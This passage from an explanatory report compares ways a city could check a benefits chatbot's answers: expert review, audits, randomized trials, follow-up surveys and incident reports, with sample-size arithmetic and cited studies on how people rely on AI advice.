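Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, which most caseworkers could have answered alone (though only four of the 35 questions were easy). The caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had a correlation of only 0.04 with its actual accuracy. Trained staff were little better at judging the chatbot than the lay people in studies of satisfaction, so the city may not catch the assistant's errors by putting a caseworker between it and the resident.

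The trial still left out much of what happens in practice. The caseworkers didn't have to decide what to ask, because the question and the suggestion were already on the screen. Gosciak and colleagues describe these as almost ideal conditions for access to a chatbot. Also, 37% of the caseworkers failed an attention check. A single session couldn't show whether people keep using a chatbot, either. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week pilot of a benefits chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles, in which usage tended to decline.

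Other trials record what happens to people as well as how they answer test questions. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), some patients received advice from a chatbot before they visited a clinic. The study reports that doctors prescribed medication in 88.8% of the control group's visits, and that the rate was 4.5 percentage points lower for patients who had received the advice. These patients were also 1.1 percentage points less likely to come back within two weeks, a relative reduction of 7%.

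Neither result shows that the advice was good. Patients may have returned less often because they were healthier or because they felt better prepared, and the researchers don't treat the difference as direct evidence of better clinical outcomes. Fewer prescriptions could mean fewer unnecessary drugs or fewer necessary ones. A trial needs an outcome where it's clear which direction is better. For the city, that could be whether people reported the job within 10 days. Fewer calls to the benefits office wouldn't be clear evidence of better answers, because people who believe a wrong answer don't call either.

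Trials also need many participants. Suppose 60% of residents with a new job report it on time without the assistant, and the city hopes that using it will raise this to 65%. A trial would need about 1,470 residents in each group, by the formula for comparing two periods. But the city can hardly forbid anyone to use a public service. It could instead invite a random half of the residents to use the assistant and compare everyone invited with everyone else. If the invitation raises the share who use the assistant by only 30 percentage points, the expected difference between the groups shrinks from 5 points to 1.5, and the trial needs about 16,600 residents in each group.

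### Asking users again later

A follow-up survey can reach people after they have acted on an answer. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually large one by the UK AI Security Institute and a company, Limbic AI. The researchers had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, then questioned them again two to three weeks later. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies.

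About 95% of participants answered the second survey, and 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Even when the advice had serious consequences or was hard to reverse, over 60% reported following it. People who followed the advice rated it about one point higher, on a five-point scale, for making them feel better than those who hadn't, and their well-being had also improved more.

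These figures don't show that the advice worked, because people in the control group who followed suggestions about their hobbies also felt better than those who didn't, by about as much. Overall, discussing a problem brought no lasting gain in well-being over chatting about hobbies. People who are ready to change something in their lives may be both more likely to follow advice and more likely to feel better afterwards. Without a comparison group, an operator might have credited the chatbot with an improvement that it may not have caused.

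The participants reported their own behaviour, and some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. The study didn't establish whether technical advice was accurate, and a filter removed potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. Its response rate is far higher than a city could expect from residents who hadn't signed up for research.

For the benefits assistant, the most useful questions would be about actions. The city can compare the answer to "When did you report your job?" with the case record, if the resident agrees. Asking "Did anything about your household change?" could prompt the resident to mention the brother. As with ratings, the city shouldn't ask before the consequences have had time to appear.

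### Complaints and incident reports

Complaints, appeals and incident reports start from harm that someone has noticed, so they can reveal a kind of error that nobody thought to test for. Rao and colleagues mention several public databases of AI incidents, but each has its own criteria, and there is no settled definition of an AI incident. Workshop participants added that organisations have little incentive to report incidents, and that existing efforts depend heavily on news coverage.

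The number of reports therefore isn't an error rate. Wrong advice that leads to one eviction may be in the newspaper the next day. If a wrong figure costs 5,000 residents $4 a month each, the total loss is $20,000 a month, but no one may find it worth their time to report. The literature that Rao and colleagues reviewed raises the same problem, that harm spread over thousands of people may be invisible in any single case.

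Comparing two separate sources of reports can give a rough idea of how many cases both have missed. Suppose the city asks residents on its appeal form whether they relied on the assistant, and in one month 40 people say that it gave them the 30-day limit. A local advice charity finds 60 such people among its clients. With their permission, the city compares the lists and finds eight people on both. The charity therefore found eight of the 40 people known from appeals, or 20%. If its 60 clients are also 20% of everyone the assistant misled, then it misled 300 people, and the two lists together contain only 92 of them.

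Epidemiologists use this method to estimate how many cases of a disease have gone unrecorded. It assumes that being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other. If the charity helps its clients to appeal, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. With only eight people on both lists, the margin of error from chance alone is about half the estimate. Even so, the city could conclude that the chatbot probably misled more than 40 residents.

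### What each check finds, when and at what cost

The table compares the checks for the benefits assistant. The costs are based on assumed times of five minutes to score an answer, another 15 minutes to write a reference answer, ten minutes for a follow-up call and two hours to investigate a report.

| Check | What it can find | What it misses | Time to a result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review of 500 random answers | false or incomplete answers to real questions | unmentioned facts and what residents did next | about a week | 42 hours |
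| Outside audit with 200 questions | outdated rules and missing caveats | problems the auditor didn't think to ask about | a few weeks, then days for each repeat | 67 hours, then 17 for each repeat |
| Trial with random invitations | whether the assistant changes what residents achieve | the reason for a result, and rare harm | up to a year | 16,600 invitations and access to 33,200 case records |
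| Follow-up calls to 200 users | misunderstandings and unmentioned facts | people who don't respond, and errors they haven't noticed | about a month | 33 hours |
| Complaints and incident reports | serious or unexpected harm | small losses and errors nobody noticed | weeks to months | 2 hours for each report |

How well a check works depends on the error. If one answer in 200 is based on the old page with the 30-day limit, a random sample of 500 has a 92% chance of including at least one, and an expert who works from the current rules will recognise it. An outside audit that asks about the deadline could find the error on the first day. Complaints would arrive only after residents had missed the deadline.

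The error involving the brother is harder to find. Expert reviewers will pass the answer unless they look for questions the assistant should have asked. An audit will catch the error if the test question doesn't mention the household and the reference answer requires the assistant to ask about it. Follow-up calls could reveal it within a month. Otherwise the city may discover it only when it checks the resident's household and asks her to pay money back.

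Among these checks, only the trial with random invitations is designed to include people who never use the assistant, because it compares everyone invited with everyone else, whether or not they asked anything. But it draws its participants from the city's case records, which don't include people who are entitled to the housing supplement but have never applied. To count them, the city would have to survey its whole population, or compare the number of people who receive the supplement with an estimate of how many qualify.
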